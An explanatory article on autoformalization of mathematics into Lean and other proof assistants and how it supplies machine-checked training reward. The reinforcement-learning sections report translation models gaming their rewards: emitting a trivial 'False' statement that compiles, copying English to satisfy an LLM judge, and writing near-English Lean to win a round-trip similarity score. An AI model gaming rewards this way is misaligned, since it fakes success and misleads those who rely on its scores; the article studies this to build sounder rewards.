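# Autoformalization and the Supply of Formally Verifiable Training Reward

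## What a proof checker can reward

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics or software requirements from natural language into a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every inference. Researchers have wanted it to verify mathematics that people have already written down, and to supply AI systems with practice problems that a machine can grade without a human. The second use has led to the claim that translation limits how much machine-checked reward exists for AI training.

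The translation is usually into the formal language of a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. People, and increasingly AI systems, use the language to write definitions, statements and proofs. A claim written in it is a formal statement, whether or not anyone has proved it. Most users build on a library of earlier definitions and theorems. Lean's main library is Mathlib, which a community of volunteers reviews.

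### What the kernel guarantees

People rarely write out a Lean proof inference by inference. They write tactics, short commands that call programs for simplifying, calculating or searching. These programs can be long and can contain bugs. That matters less than one might expect, because each tactic has to produce a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's core logic, and a separate small program called the kernel checks that term. Lean's own manual describes a kernel that does nothing except check proof terms, so that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system. It follows, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, that a proof may come from an arbitrarily complicated program without anyone having to trust that program. The program may as well be a language model. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give this as the reason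 why Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics. (Kernels have had bugs of their own, and developers have written independent versions to catch them.)

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, when the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel checks that the theorem has a valid proof, but not that the theorem means what was intended. The manual also describes stricter checks, up to a procedure for proofs whose author may be trying to cheat. Even that procedure assumes, among other things, that a person wrote down the intended statement correctly.

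Both questions came up in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Instead of a paper, he released roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which is too much for any human to digest, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. The kernel could check those lines, but not whether the theorem at the end was Riemann's 1859 conjecture or something easier under the same name. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked separately that the formal wording matched the accepted definition, according to a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). According to the same report, there were five main theorems, few enough for experts to read closely, but training a model takes thousands of statements.

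### One problem in English and in Lean

A small example shows how much a translator decides. In 2022 OpenAI published several proofs by an early Lean prover (an AI system that searches for proofs of given formal statements). One of the problems, which OpenAI adapted from an American high-school contest, is to prove that for every integer n of at least 9,

((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n!

is a perfect square. Here n!, "n factorial", is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. On paper the proof takes a line or two. Since (n + 2)! equals (n + 2) · (n + 1)!, the numerator is (n + 1) · (n + 1)!, and division by n! leaves (n + 1)². In Lean 3, the version of the language that OpenAI used, each part of the claim has its own piece of code:

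| In English | In Lean 3 |
|---|---|
| For every integer n | `(n : ℕ)` |
| that is at least 9, | `(h0 : 9 ≤ n)` |
| some whole number squared equals | `∃ x : ℕ, (x:ℝ)^2 =` |
| the expression with the factorials. | `(nat.factorial (n + 2) - nat.factorial (n + 1)) / nat.factorial n` |

The code makes n a natural number where the English has an integer, which is harmless because n is at least 9, as the assumption `h0` states. The translator kept this assumption, although the algebra holds for every natural number n and `h0` does not appear in the proof below. Without it, the theorem would be stronger than the one in the problem.

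"Is a perfect square" has been translated as "there exists a natural number x whose square equals the expression". If the translator had written ℝ, for the real numbers, instead of ℕ after x, the theorem would mean only that the expression is not negative, because every non-negative real number is the square of some real number. Lean would also accept that version and a proof of it without warning.

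The easiest choice to overlook is `(x:ℝ)`, which tells Lean to treat x as a real number in the equation. Lean then treats the rest of the equation the same way, so subtraction and division have their ordinary meanings. With Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division rounds down, so 7 / 2 is 3. Either reading gives a true theorem in this problem, because the numerator is positive and n! divides it exactly, but leaving out `(x:ℝ)` would change the claim in some other problems.

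The proof has three steps:

```
begin
  use n + 1,
  field_simp [nat.factorial_ne_zero, pow_succ'],
  ring_exp
end
```

The first step uses n + 1 as the required x; OpenAI reports that its model generated this step entirely by itself. The second clears the fraction, using the fact that a factorial is never zero, and the third confirms by algebra that the two sides are equal. The kernel checks these steps against the formal statement, but it doesn't check the translator's choices, so it can't establish that the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as its natural-language source.

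### Reward from a mechanical check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If people or other models do the scoring, their mistakes become part of what the model learns, and an attempt that only looks right can score well. A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check instead. With a proof checker, the reward can simply be 1 if the kernel accepts the model's proof of a given formal statement and 0 otherwise.

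Unlike other checks, a proof checker needs no model answer, so it can reward proofs of theorems that nobody has yet proved. It also checks the whole argument, whereas comparing final answers would miss a faulty step on the way to a correct result. The length of a proof is no obstacle in principle, as the Riemann proof showed.

OpenAI likened formal mathematics to games, where AI had done very well, because a program can check a proof just as it can determine who won a game. But a Go program can keep earning reward by playing against itself, since its opponent improves as it does and the games stay suitably difficult. A prover has no opponent, only a set of statements, and when a statement is too hard, there is no obvious way to derive easier ones from it. OpenAI therefore collected statements of varying difficulty by hand, without proofs. The model searched for proofs, trained on the ones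 Lean accepted, and searched again, for eight rounds.

### Four kinds of translation

Autoformalization is meant to take over that human share, but the word covers four jobs, and they contribute to training in different ways.

Statement translation turns a single claim, such as the factorial problem, into a single formal statement, assuming a library already contains the definitions it needs. Each successful translation gives a prover a new problem on which it can earn reward.

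Proof translation expresses a particular written argument in the formal language. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from theorem proving, where any valid proof will do. The kernel can confirm that the translated proof is valid, but not that it follows the original argument. For training, a translated proof is more a worked example than a new problem.

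Theory translation covers a whole body of mathematics, with its definitions, notation, lemmas and theorems. In Min and colleagues' example from Euclidean geometry, a library needs points, basic relations between them and axioms, then angles and triangles built on those, then notation and supporting lemmas, before anyone can state the Pythagorean theorem. In April 2026 they wrote that the best method translated 71.4% of the statements at the top of this structure, but that people had built everything underneath and no method had attempted those lower layers. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company Axiom Math announced in November that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages centred on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Errors do more damage at this level than in a lone statement,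 because a wrong definition affects every theorem that uses it.

The fourth job is to turn a software requirement into a specification, a formal description of what a program must do. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's original designer, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and then proved the code correct, where ordinary practice would only have tested it. One theorem from that project establishes that decompressing the compressed data returns the original for any input under a gibibyte. This property is valuable in a compression program, but a program that left its input unchanged would also have it.

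### Early proposals and results

The idea of obtaining training problems by translation predates the models that now do the translating. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an AI system that learns to read mathematics and formalize it with minimal human help. In the slides for his conference talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, he named forerunners as far back as John McCarthy, who wrote in 1961 about computer programs for checking proofs.

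Szegedy's 2019 draft of the paper argues that a system working purely in formal language needs a wide range of formal statements for training and testing. The system might invent its own, but it would need a criterion for which statements are interesting, and nobody knew how to define one. Human mathematics was the safest source, but only a tiny part of it was formal, so the system would have to process the rest from natural language. Szegedy expected translation and proving to help each other, since a better translator supplies more statements and a better prover can fill larger gaps in informal arguments. He also warned that if the filter on candidate translations were too weak, the system would train on its own mistranslations and produce steadily worse translations.

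The first results with large language models came in 2022, in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy. The researchers gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few competition problems written in both English and Isabelle, and asked it to translate more. Competition problems usually ask for an answer, but a formal statement has to be a proposition, so they first appended the answer to each problem. They inspected 150 translations by hand and judged 38 (25.3%) perfect. The most common fault was a mismatch between an informal concept and its formal counterpart. For instance, the model often failed to connect "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum.

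They then had Codex translate 3,908 problems, and 3,363 (86%) of the translations were syntactically correct Isabelle. A prover searched for proofs of these, trained on what it found, and repeated the process. It proved 782 statements in the first round and 1,011 in the second. With this training, its success rate on the test portion of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems formalized by hand, rose from 29.9% to 35.2%.

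These figures are out of date as measures of ability, but newer systems have not settled the experiment's question of how much faithful translation matters for training a prover. If the hand inspection was representative, most of the statements in the training pool were unfaithful, yet the prover still improved. A checked proof of a mistranslated problem is still a correct proof of some statement, and a prover may learn technique from it.

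### The premises of the bottleneck claim

The claim that translation limits the supply of verifiable reward rests on four premises, which later sections test separately.

1. **A proof checker can reward work only on formal statements.** This is close to true by definition. Its importance depends on how much training needs a proof checker in the first place, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems by informal reasoning alone.

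2. **Few formal statements exist compared with the mathematics available in natural language.** In 2022 Wu and colleagues put one of the largest formal libraries at just 180 megabytes. Alpöge's proof and Axiom's library together come to about 33 million lines, so the count needs redoing, although a line of proof is not a new problem to prove.

3. **Translation is the main way to get more.** Min and colleagues call it the most scalable source of paired informal and formal data. Its competitors are statements that models invent for themselves and formalization by hand, and slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe the cost of rolling out the latter across the mathematical literature as prohibitive.

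4. **Translation is unreliable, or hard to check.** These are different faults. A translator that often errs would do little harm if a cheap and sound test could discard its errors, because one could simply ask it again. Min and colleagues write that no sound automated way exists to compare a formal statement with its informal source.

Even if all four premises hold, another limit might apply first. If the prover always or never proves a statement, the training algorithm cannot use that statement to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The supply of useful reward therefore depends on the prover's ability as well as on the number of faithful statements.

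## What existing formal libraries can state

The factorial problem was easy to write in Lean partly because Mathlib already had definitions of natural numbers, real numbers and factorials. If the library lacks a concept, the translator has to define it first. As of January 2026, for example, Mathlib had no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use all the time. According to the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), this was simply because nobody had typed it in.

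Suppose that a translator needs J₀, the simplest Bessel function, and defines it by its infinite series:

J₀(x) = 1 − (x/2)²/(1!)² + (x/2)⁴/(2!)² − (x/2)⁶/(3!)² + …

If the translator writes plus signs throughout, the result is a different function, I₀. Lean gives no error, since I₀ is a legitimate function and the library contains no other J₀ to compare it with. Some true claims about J₀ become false when translated this way. For instance, J₀(x) is never greater than 1 for real x, but I₀(x) is greater than 1 for every real x except 0, so a prover could not prove the translated claim. Other claims, such as J₀(−x) = J₀(x), hold for both functions. A prover could prove that one and earn full reward, and the reward would not reveal the mistake.

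Lean users can also put the problem off by writing `sorry` in place of a missing definition or proof. Yang-Hui He recommends this to physicists, who could assume that a definition of a quantum field theory exists and keep calculating. This suits people who mean to fill the gap later, but it doesn't help with training, because until someone fills the gap, the statement isn't about quantum field theory in particular.

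### The definitions behind one sentence

Stating research mathematics in a formal library often takes far more than one new definition. One example is the sentence "X is a perfectoid space". Peter Scholze introduced these spaces in 2012 and used them to prove new cases of an important conjecture in arithmetic geometry. *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (Buzzard, Commelin and Massot, 2019) describes how they were defined in Lean. The final definition takes only a few lines, but those lines won't compile until every term in them is defined. The table shows part of this chain of definitions in rough terms, where p is a prime number.

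| Term | Rough meaning | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectoid space | A space that looks, near every point, like the adic spectrum of a perfectoid ring | Adic spectra, perfectoid rings, sheaves |
| Perfectoid ring | A complete Huber ring in which, among other conditions, every element of a certain subring is a p-th power up to a multiple of p | Huber rings, completeness |
| Adic spectrum | A set of valuations (generalized absolute values) on a Huber ring, with a topology and a ring attached to each open subset | Valuations, completions, fractions in topological rings |
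| Huber ring | A ring with a topology that, on some open subring, comes from the powers of a finitely generated ideal | Topological rings, ideals |

The chain continues down to undergraduate algebra and topology. Hartnett's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future* (Quanta Magazine, October 2020) reports that the three mathematicians had to combine more than 3,000 definitions, with 30,000 connections between them. Mathlib supplied some of these. The rest took months of work and thousands of lines of code, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019).

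Ordinary mathematical writing also has chains of this kind. In the Stacks Project, the algebraic geometry reference that Axiom's agents translated, one of the 21,390 items depends on 6,818 others, according to the project's *Statistics*. A specialist has learned most of such a chain over the years and rarely has to think about it.

The adic spectrum also shows how much judgement a definition can involve. It has two natural topologies, which a theorem in the literature proves are the same, so mathematicians can treat the definition as "both of them". Proving that theorem in Lean would probably have taken months. Buzzard and colleagues knew the theorem but left it out, chose the topology that made their later steps easier, and explained their choice. Whether their definition matches the literature may therefore depend on a theorem that Lean has not checked.

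One way to test a definition is to prove that familiar examples satisfy it. The team proved that the p-adic numbers form a Huber ring, and in doing so found that they had stated some definitions too rigidly for Lean's type system. Their only example of a perfectoid space was the empty space. This is weak evidence that the definition is correct, because a definition so strict that nothing else satisfied it would pass the same test. Buzzard (2021), in *What is the point of computers?*, recalls that the team also lacked too many prerequisites to formalize any of Scholze's serious theorems about perfectoid spaces.

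New definitions must also be compatible with existing ones. When the team added an algebraic structure they needed on submodules, Lean could find two versions of the same structure on ideals and did not treat them as equal. The solution was to change Mathlib, and that part of the project stopped for a week until the maintainers accepted the change.

### How large the libraries are

The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems in Mathlib, by 588 contributors. Eberl's *The Archive of Formal Proofs* gives figures for the main collection of Isabelle proofs, which he helps to edit. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives line counts for Mathlib, Rocq's Mathematical Components library and the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant.

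| Library | Lines (2025) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (Lean) | 1.9 million | 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems |
| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | 5.3 million | 929 articles with about 300,000 lemmas; definitions make up about 10% of the text |
| Mizar Mathematical Library | 3.7 million | Mathematics |
| Mathematical Components (Rocq) | 150,000 | Mathematics; the Rocq proofs of the Four Colour and Feit–Thompson theorems are each of similar size |

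The line counts are a poor guide to what a translator can state. About half of the Isabelle archive's articles analyse or verify particular algorithms, so Baanen and colleagues consider Mizar's library arguably the larger one for mathematics. Eberl adds that most entries in the archive are not used by any other entry. He describes all the Rocq packages together as much bigger than the archive, but the packages are scattered, often duplicate each other and don't work together. Mathlib is smaller, but its contributors build it as a single library. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 8.4 million dependencies among 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items), or about 27 for each.

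Theorem counts also have problems. Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, asked Lean users how to count only the results that a person had stated. They explained that Mathlib's official figure includes lemmas that Lean generates automatically. It also includes many small facts that make a definition convenient to use but that no textbook would list as theorems. But the simple word search that Huch proposed would miss some real theorems. For example, it would skip a version of the Heine–Borel theorem because Mathlib records it as an "instance", a fact that Lean looks up automatically.

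These numbers complicate the premise that few formal statements exist. Mathlib and the Isabelle archive together hold more than half a million theorems and lemmas, and a prover could practise on any of them. However, people have already proved them all, many are trivial, and they are concentrated in the subjects that contributors happened to choose. (AI agents have since written far more: Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone took some fourteen million lines.)

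### Well-covered and thin subjects

The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known theorems is a common measure of how complete the libraries are. By Eberl's count, people had formalized 92 of them in Isabelle, 89 in HOL Light (another proof assistant), 82 in Lean and 79 in Rocq. These counts don't show whether a library can state a whole subject, because a famous theorem may need only a few definitions, while a translator working through a subject needs most of the definitions that its textbooks use.

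In 2020 Mathlib had most of the mathematics that students learn by the end of their second year at university. Massot told Hartnett at the time that it was "a bit ridiculous" for Lean to have perfectoid spaces but no complex analysis. Buzzard was recruiting a couple of hundred students a year at Imperial College London to formalize the undergraduate curriculum, and Yang-Hui He says this work was completed in 2023. The doctoral thesis *Semialgebraic groups and generalized affine buildings* (2024) more cautiously describes Mathlib as containing "a large part" of undergraduate mathematics.

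Beyond that level, coverage depended on who had chosen to contribute. By early 2026 Mathlib had modular forms, a central topic in number theory, but no Bessel functions, and Yang-Hui He counts theoretical physics among the least covered areas. According to Baanen and colleagues, Isabelle still had the strongest coverage of complex analysis in 2025. New projects were beginning to fill other gaps. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists a computer science library announced in August 2025 and a statistics library launched in June 2026.

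A translator can't easily fill a gap in one library by borrowing from another, because proof assistants differ in their logic and in how their libraries organize the same mathematics. *Alignment-based Translations Across Formal Systems Using Interface Theories* (2017) describes translation between them as notoriously difficult, even for statements without proofs, so that people have to formalize basic results again in each system. A problem in complex analysis might therefore have been easy to state in Isabelle but hard to state in Lean, which most recent AI work uses.

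### Formal text with an English description

Besides the right definitions, a translation model needs examples of the same claim in English and in a formal language to learn how to use them, and libraries contain fewer of these examples than their size suggests. Mathlib's contributors can attach a short English comment, called a docstring, to a definition or theorem. *A Graph of Formal Mathematics*, from a small independent project called Mathlib Graph, reports about 43,000 docstrings for 738,000 declarations, or roughly 6%. The share would be about 13% using the Lean community's own count of declarations, which is much lower. Some docstrings explain what a lemma is for instead of restating it, so even these figures may overstate the number of usable pairs.

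An English description next to formal text may not match it. The Isabelle archive's editors ask for "honesty", meaning that authors should accurately formalize what they claim to. But Eberl acknowledges that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee this.

One way to get more pairs is to train on benchmarks such as miniF2F, which contain formal statements that people wrote by hand, but a benchmark cannot fairly test a model that has trained on its problems. Another is to have a language model write English descriptions for the theorems that lack them. This takes little human effort, but unless a person checks each pair, its accuracy depends on how accurately the model translates the formal statement.

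### Why people formalized so little

In 2020 Szegedy, then at Google, told Hartnett that the formalized share of mathematics was "way less than one-thousandth of one percent". His figure was a guess and is now out of date. Still, researchers had first proposed formalizing all of mathematics more than 25 years earlier.

The QED manifesto, published anonymously in 1994, called for a single computer database of all mathematical knowledge, with every proof checked by machine. Two conferences followed, but by 1996 the project had apparently dissolved, having produced only discussions and plans. Wiedijk argued in 2007 that it failed mainly because very few people worked on formalization, which had no compelling application, and because formal mathematics didn't look enough like ordinary mathematics. *QED Reloaded* recounts that he chose four theorems that mathematicians find unproblematic, from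 calculus, abstract algebra, category theory and set theory. No proof assistant could handle all four with natural definitions and notation.

AI has weakened the first reason. Companies now want mathematics that a machine can check, and some new funding goes to the library. The Lean FRO records a donation of $10 million in July 2025, half of it for a new organisation to support Mathlib.

Formalization took a lot of expert time for as long as people did it by hand. Buzzard and colleagues estimated in 2019 that formalizing Scholze's results would take "many person-decades". The thesis *Semialgebraic groups and generalized affine buildings* formalizes some of its definitions and one direction of one theorem. This showed that a computer could verify new research, but it took so much time that the thesis advises against doing the same for most new results.

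Finished code also needs maintenance. Lean 3 code did not work in Lean 4, and the community took ten months to convert about a million lines of Mathlib, even with a program that did part of the translation. Formalizing something new also tends to reveal basic material missing from the library. Eberl writes that only a few people can move such material into Isabelle's core library, and that they are usually busy with other things.

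Mathlib requires a review of every contribution. Lean can accept a proof that rests on a badly designed definition, which later contributors would then have to work around or replace. In August 2025, Baanen and colleagues counted about 30 maintainers who could approve changes, most of whom also had teaching, supervision or administrative duties. Reviewing earns them little academic credit, since a review is not a publication. About 1,500 proposed changes were open at the time. A faster translator would lengthen that queue if its definitions went through the same review.

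## Translating a mathematical statement into Lean

When Mathlib has all the definitions that a statement needs, the simplest way to translate it is to ask a general language model. Researchers have also trained smaller models for translation and built agents that search Mathlib and repair their drafts. The specially trained models did best on the test sets commonly used in 2025, but by autumn 2026 the newest general models had overtaken at least some of them.

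### Prompting a general model

Wu and colleagues (2022) put a few finished translations in the prompt before the new problem, and this approach still serves as a baseline. Newer prompts rely more on instructions. *MathAdv* (2026) instructs the model to write Lean 4 with no Lean 3 syntax and to give the statement without its proof. It also instructs the model to use Mathlib's definitions and to write its own only for concepts Mathlib lacks. This last instruction reduces the risk of errors like the one in the Bessel example.

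Until recently, general models often failed because they could not write valid Lean. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o a few examples and had it translate ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate-level statements. Only 4.0% of the translations compiled, but most of those (3.2% of the total) also satisfied an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a formal statement is faithful to the original. Later that year, GPT-5 reached 44.6% on the test portion of ProofNet, according to *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Nearly all published success rates for translators depend on such judges, which also make mistakes.

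### Fine-tuning on pairs

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. For translation, each example pairs an English statement with its Lean version, and the model learns to predict the Lean from the English. Lean Workbook, a common source, has about 25,200 pairs. It collected contest problems from an online forum, translated them with a model trained by the same team, and filtered the output.

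Other researchers start from formal text. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes TheoremLlama, a system built by fine-tuning a small model on about 100,000 Mathlib theorems paired with English descriptions written by Google's Gemini. The descriptions may contain mistakes, and another drawback is that Mathlib's many small lemmas don't much resemble textbook exercises.

Fine-tuning on more pairs does not guarantee a better translator. Huang and colleagues collected 5,273 problems from 14 undergraduate textbooks and tested models on 1,000 of them. RAutoformalizer, fine-tuned on 243,000 pairs, produced translations that passed both Lean and the judge for 6.2% of the tested problems. A different 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on Lean Workbook's 25,200 pairs, reached 7.5%.

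Fine-tuning treats the translation in each training pair as the only right answer, although a statement usually has several faithful translations. It penalizes a harmless change of variable name almost as much as a wrong inequality sign, which may make the translation unfaithful.

### Rewarding the translator

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own translations and learns from their scores. Most of the work on translation uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model translates the same statement several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

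advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Two checks can supply the reward. Let C be 1 if Lean accepts the translation with `sorry` in place of a proof, and 0 otherwise. Let M be 1 if an LLM judge finds that the translation means the same as the original statement, and 0 otherwise. The table shows each attempt's advantage in a group of four, under three possible rewards.

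| Attempt | r = C | r = C × M | r = C + M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | +1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Right meaning, doesn't compile | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

With C alone, a wrong translation does as well as a faithful one, provided that it compiles. When Huang and colleagues trained a model this way, it soon gave the same kind of answer to every problem. For a theorem about complex functions it wrote:

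```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

All its translations compiled, but the judge accepted none. No prover can prove `False`, so it would only be a useless training problem. The same reward also allows vacuous statements, which are true for a trivial reason, such as contradictory assumptions. These would do more harm, because a prover could earn reward on them without learning any mathematics. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, also reports vacuous output when type-checking is the only reward.

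Using M alone fails in the opposite way. Huang and colleagues' model copied English from the problem into its answers, which passed the judge 74.7% of the time but almost never compiled.

FormaRL therefore uses C × M as the reward, which is 1 only if an attempt passes both checks. The method needs English statements but no Lean translations of them. Training on 859 statements from miniF2F and ProofNet raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, from 2.4% to 9.6% on the textbook problems. The same model fine-tuned on Lean Workbook scored 7.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, the FormaRL model scored 33.6% and the fine-tuned one 21.2%.

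These rates are probably too high. When people reviewed sample translations that had compiled, they accepted 38.8%, while the judge had accepted 50.4%. Huang and colleagues print one output from the model trained with both checks that assumes every set of complex numbers is open. That assumption is false, so the theorem is vacuous. Only C is a mechanical check, so the translator's own reward is not fully verifiable, even when its translations later provide verifiable reward for a prover.

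*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the scores from the two checks, C + M, so the model can still learn from a hard statement on which no attempt passes both. But `False` earns half marks, and it could get a positive advantage in a group with no full success. The training probably limits this danger, because the model starts from Kimina-Autoformalizer, an existing fine-tuned translator, and the algorithm penalizes it for moving too far from that starting point.

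In a second stage, translations that pass both checks go to a prover, and the model learns to prefer those the prover proved. This favours wording that is convenient for the prover, but it could also favour a mistranslation that the judge missed if it happens to be easier to prove.

Yu and colleagues tested the resulting model on 495 proof problems from China's university entrance examination. With six attempts per problem, Kimina-Autoformalizer produced at least one acceptable translation for 49% of the problems. The new model did so for 67% after the first stage and 71% after both stages. On problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, the figures were 10%, 25% and 30%. Better translations also led to more finished proofs. Replacing Kimina-Autoformalizer with the final model increased the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2's successes on the examination problems by 42%.

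### Replacing the judge

Some training rewards don't need a judge's verdict. If the training data include a reference translation, an equivalence check can test whether a prover derives the new statement from the reference and the reference from the new statement. Where no reference exists, a program can turn two texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how similar they are. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* combines Lean's type-check with both kinds of signal. Its best model produced statements that compiled on the first attempt 26.0% of the time, up from 17.3%, but made only modest gains on the equivalence check.

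Cycle consistency applies the similarity measure to a round trip. One model translates the English statement x into Lean, giving y. A second model g, which training leaves unchanged, translates y back into English, and the reward is

r = cos(e(x), e(g(y))),

where e gives the embedding of a sentence and cos, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the Lean text has lost part of the meaning, the back-translation should lose it too.

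In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, a Stanford course project, Shebzukhov (2026) tried this with a 2-billion-parameter model. The average similarity on Putnam problems rose from 0.42 after fine-tuning to 0.56 after reinforcement learning. But the reward does not require the translation to compile, and the model sometimes wrote Lean so close to English that the back-translator repeated the original statement, which earned a perfect score. The evaluation used the same back-translator and similarity measure as the training, so it shares this weakness. Shebzukhov proposes adding a check that the Lean compiles to the reward. Even then, two sentences that differ by one decisive word may have very similar embeddings.

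### Translating, criticizing and revising

People who formalize mathematics rarely get a statement right on the first try, so they reread and revise it. ReForm trains a model to do the same within a single answer, without running Lean. The model writes a formal statement, critiques it against the English, revises it in response, and repeats this until it finds nothing wrong.

Rewarding only the final translation would say little about the critiques. A model could learn to write empty ones, or could lose credit for a good critique because it made a mistake later. Chen and colleagues therefore use two kinds of reward. The final translation earns 1 if it compiles and an LLM judge accepts it, and each critique earns 1 if another language model finds it accurate. Training then works backwards from the end of the answer. The credit for round t is

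G(t) = r(t) + γ · G(t + 1), limited to between 0 and 1,

where r(t) is the reward for that round's critique and γ is a discount of at most 1. The credit for the final translation is just its own reward.

If the first critique in a two-round answer correctly finds an error, but the second wrongly approves the revised statement and the final translation is unfaithful, the first round still gets 1, while the second round and the final translation get 0. If instead the first critique is wrong, the second is right and the final translation is faithful, the final translation and the second round each get 1 (with γ = 0.9, the second round's credit is 1.9 before the limit). The first round gets 0.9 because it came before a success. GRPO then compares these credits across all rounds of all attempts at the same statement.

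Reinforcement learning helped only with the upper limit in place. On the Putnam problems, it raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter version of ReForm from 49.4% to 57.3%. Without the limit, it lowered the score to 48.9%, and scores on the other three test sets also fell. Removing the reward for critiques lowered the Putnam score to 52.1% but made no difference on miniF2F or ProofNet. A model that Chen and colleagues trained on the same data to translate in one pass scored 40.8% on the Putnam problems, so revising helped even before reinforcement learning.

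The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 72.7% over four test sets, against 50.1% for the best earlier specialist model and 42.4% for GPT-5. Human checkers accepted 69.4% of the smaller version's translations on ProofNet, close to the judge's 65.6%. The extra accuracy required more computation, as the smaller model's answers grew from about 2,300 to 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) during training.

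### An agent at work

An agent can use outside tools while it translates. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from GPT-5.2 that can get a first draft from Herald, a specialized translator, look up names in Mathlib, search the web, and run its draft in Lean to see the error messages. One undergraduate statement it had to translate was, in short, that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix.

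An agent might begin with this draft:

```
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix n n ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

Lean rejects it with a type mismatch, because `n` is a number and `Matrix` expects something else in that position. The agent looks up `Matrix` and finds that Mathlib labels rows and columns by the elements of a type, not by a size. For an n × n matrix the usual choice is `Fin n`, the type whose elements are the numbers from 0 to n − 1. The agent changes the first line:

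```
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
```

Now the statement compiles, and an agent that relies on error messages would stop here. The final answer from Zhang and colleagues' agent had the same closure assumptions and the same conclusion, and it is false. Some matrices have no inverse, but Mathlib's inverse operation has to return something for every matrix, and for those it returns the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies all the assumptions but does not contain the identity (unless n is 0). To find the problem, the agent would have to look up `⁻¹` as well, although Lean had not complained about it. The repair is one more assumption, that every matrix in G is invertible:

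```
    (hunit : ∀ A ∈ G, IsUnit A)
```

The English leaves this assumption unstated, because for a mathematician a set closed under inverses contains only matrices that have one.

Zhang and colleagues measured what each tool contributed on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two LLM judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10. Without tools, 23.8% of GPT-5.2's translations compiled and 19.8% were accepted. Error messages alone raised these figures to 89.4% and 56.0%, so over a third of the translations that compiled still failed the judges' check on meaning. Search alone raised the accepted share to 35.2%, but added little once the agent had error messages. With error messages available, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps, perhaps partly because harder statements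 take longer.

Error messages don't show whether a formal statement has the intended meaning, so some systems check this separately. *LeanFlow* (2026) describes an agent workflow that compares each formal statement with its source before a prover can attempt it.

### Several translations of one statement

The matrix statement also has more than one faithful translation. G can be a set of matrices, each assumed to be invertible, or a subset of `GL (Fin n) ℝ`, Mathlib's group of invertible matrices. The second is easier to prove because the group laws apply directly to the elements of G, while the first needs extra lemmas about matrices. A translator that produces only one version may give the prover the harder one.

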